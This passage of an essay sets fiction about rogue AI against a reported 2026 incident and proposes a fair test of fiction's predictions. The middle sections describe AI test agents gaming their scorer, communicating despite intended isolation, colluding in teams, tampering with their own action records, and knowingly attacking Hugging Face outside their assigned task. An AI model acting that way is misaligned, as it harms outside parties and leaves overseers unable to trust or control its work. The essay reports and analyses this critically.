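They nevertheless draw a larger conclusion from Gemini's answers about the paperclip machine. Those answers reflected the fact that people who ask for paperclips don't want to be turned into them. They suggest that general intelligence comes with common sense, so an AI that badly misunderstands its instructions is unlikely to be powerful in many areas. They call this the "Paperclip Paradox" and think it makes Bostrom's scenario unlikely.

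This is a good argument against a machine like the WAU in *SOMA*, which understands very little. But Bostrom's machine could know exactly what its owners meant and still not act on it, and a test of understanding can't rule that out. We have to observe how capable systems behave to find out whether they will act against instructions they understand.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. Each agent had to exploit a specific weakness in a specific program, and an automatic scorer checked whether it had succeeded. During the tests, a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

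OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, and also wrote its own report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

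The trouble started because some tasks were unintentionally impossible, with weaknesses that could not be exploited in the way the task required. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours of making contact, they could produce the correct final answer to any task without doing the work. They still judged it risky to submit, because they had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would check how they got the answer. So they tried to make the cheating look legitimate and to learn more about the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

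As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried the agents. The agents' existing answers would have passed, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer. OpenAI's early account, reported by The Decoder, gave a simpler motive, that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Greenblatt (2026), briefly summarising Wijk and colleagues' investigation, says that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, while others wanted passwords or computing resources they could share. Agents also recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, but went ahead.

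That last finding shows that a capable system can understand the limits of its task and ignore them, which the questions about HAL couldn't show. This weakens the Paperclip Paradox as a general rule. The attack doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were misleading, because OpenAI's agents were different models.

The account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They inferred the motives of the agents they were studying from those agents' written reasoning, which may not show what produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the investigators' report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they note it. They did not check OpenAI's own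 report, and their remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

### Which stories it resembles

The incident most closely resembles stories about a misspecified objective. OpenAI used a score to measure skill, and the agents pursued the score, as the boat-racing program did and, to some extent, the WAU. But machines like the WAU follow their orders too literally, while OpenAI's agents were told to use a particular weakness and looked for ways around that instruction. The incident matches "literal pursuit of a goal" very well if the phrase means chasing whatever earns a passing mark, but not if it means doing exactly what the instructions say.

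The agents' coordination also matches the fiction. They formed teams, divided up the work and agreed on signals for stopping or vetoing something. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. Lem's swarm in *The Invincible* also acts together, but its members have no language and no recognisable plan. The agents worked more like poorly supervised human colleagues, writing each other tens of thousands of messages.

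In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer called AM hates humanity so much that it keeps five people alive to torture them. The investigators' account of the agents contains nothing like this, and no obvious malice. According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely seemed motivated even to deceive people, and a typical example of the worst cases was harmful code that an agent submitted with a misleading description. The agents did try to tamper with the records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the scorer.

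The robots in *R.U.R.* issue a manifesto calling on all robots to kill mankind. The agents in July announced no revolt and made no demands, so anyone waiting for a declaration of war would have missed what happened.

One agent organised much of the cheating, but hundreds of others could have carried on if somebody had switched it off. HAL and Skynet, by contrast, each act alone or command everything themselves. While the agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave one another, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But another agent had started the main message board before this agent arrived, and several others were already working on similar projects.

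So a reader thinking of *The Terminator* can say that the week in July looked nothing like science fiction, while a reader thinking of Lem can look at the same week and call him a prophet. The popular idea of what fiction contains may also be wrong. Sermanet and colleagues had a model label the reasons for bad decisions by machines in 783 works. The reason was misinterpreted instructions in 14.8% of cases and self-preservation in 5.1%, and malice wasn't among the ten most common reasons. The labels are approximate because they rely on the model's memory of the plots, but they suggest that a person who remembers only evil computers has also been selective.

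### A hundred matches by luck

A diligent fan could list many details of the Hugging Face incident that some story had already described, such as machines meeting in secret, one of them taking charge, and the group tampering with the records. How impressed we should be by the list depends on how many details the fan searched through.

Suppose science fiction about AI contains 5,000 separate details, and each has a 2% chance of resembling something that later happens, purely by luck. The expected number of matches is

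5,000 × 0.02 = 100

If the details are independent, chance alone will usually produce between 80 and 120 matches. So we should expect a list of about 100 striking matches even from authors who know nothing about the future. The other 4,900 details don't appear on the list, because people rarely write articles about failed predictions. The same selection effect applies to the passages people quote from Lem.

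Even a short list of details can mislead. If a novel contains 50 details that each have a 2% chance of matching later events, it has a 64% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so most novels about AI would contain something that looks prophetic.

The 2% also depends on how close a resemblance has to be to count as a match. If the fan accepts a cloud of flying metal as a match for a group of chatting programs, the chance might rise to 4% for each detail, and the expected number of matches would double to 200 without any change in the stories or the world. People easily loosen the standard like this when they already know what happened. The matches also depend on how the incident is described, since "they stole the answers" and "they studied the examiner" would match different stories.

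Authors also copy from one another. Suppose the 5,000 details are 500 ideas that each appear in ten stories. The expected number of matches is still 100, but each matching idea now adds ten matches, so chance could easily produce 50 or 150.

Some authors may have matched reality through understanding rather than luck, as Lem did when he wrote that people would build thinking machines without knowing how they worked. If authors with understanding matched reality 4% of the time and the others 2%, we could tell the two groups apart by counting matches and misses over a few thousand details. A list of matches alone wouldn't be enough, because 100 matches could come from 2,500 details or from 5,000.

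### What a fair test would need

Somebody would have to choose the stories before looking at the events. The list of 824 works from SciFi-Benchmark is a possible starting point. The researchers published it in 2025, over a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not have chosen works for their resemblance to the attack. The list has a bias, since a language model's output is likely to cover famous works better than obscure ones. A random sample from a library catalogue would be fairer but take much more reading.

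Researchers also need to define the features in advance. "Coordination" might mean that two or more machines exchange messages in pursuit of an aim that their operators have not approved. OpenAI's agents meet that definition, but Lem's swarm doesn't because it has no operators left. Another researcher might prefer a definition that includes the swarm, which would be fine if they chose it before seeing the results. Two people should then read each story separately, preferably without knowing which incidents it will be compared with, and report how often they disagree. Arb had trouble grading Heinlein's radar network, which shows how easily a grade can change.

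The real events also need to be chosen carefully. Comparing fiction only with the attack on Hugging Face would favour dramatic stories, because that attack became famous for being extraordinary. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. The comparison should also include the many dull cases that a complete log would contain, in which an agent cheated on a programming task and nobody outside the company noticed.

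Then the researchers would count the misses in both directions. Suppose 80 of 200 stories contain a declared revolt and none of 50 logged incidents does. That is a miss for the stories, at least so far. If 30 of the incidents involve an agent trying to fool an automatic scorer, and only two of the stories contain anything like it, fiction has missed something important. *AI 2027* came closer to this kind of test than most fiction, because it made dated predictions and its team later published the ones that had failed.

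Even a complete log of early incidents can't fully show how well fiction predicted AI risk. A novel about 2100 could still prove accurate although nothing similar happened in 2026. And when a real system behaves like a fictional one, it might have learned to do so from the story, in which case the writer influenced the behavior rather than predicted it.

The researchers would also need a baseline for the score. They could use the same definitions to match the same 200 stories against 50 cases of fraud by human employees. People who cheat at work also conspire, hide records and do what earns the bonus instead of what the company wanted. If the stories fitted the frauds as well as they fitted the AI incidents, the writers would have shown that they understood cheating, but not that they knew anything special about machines.
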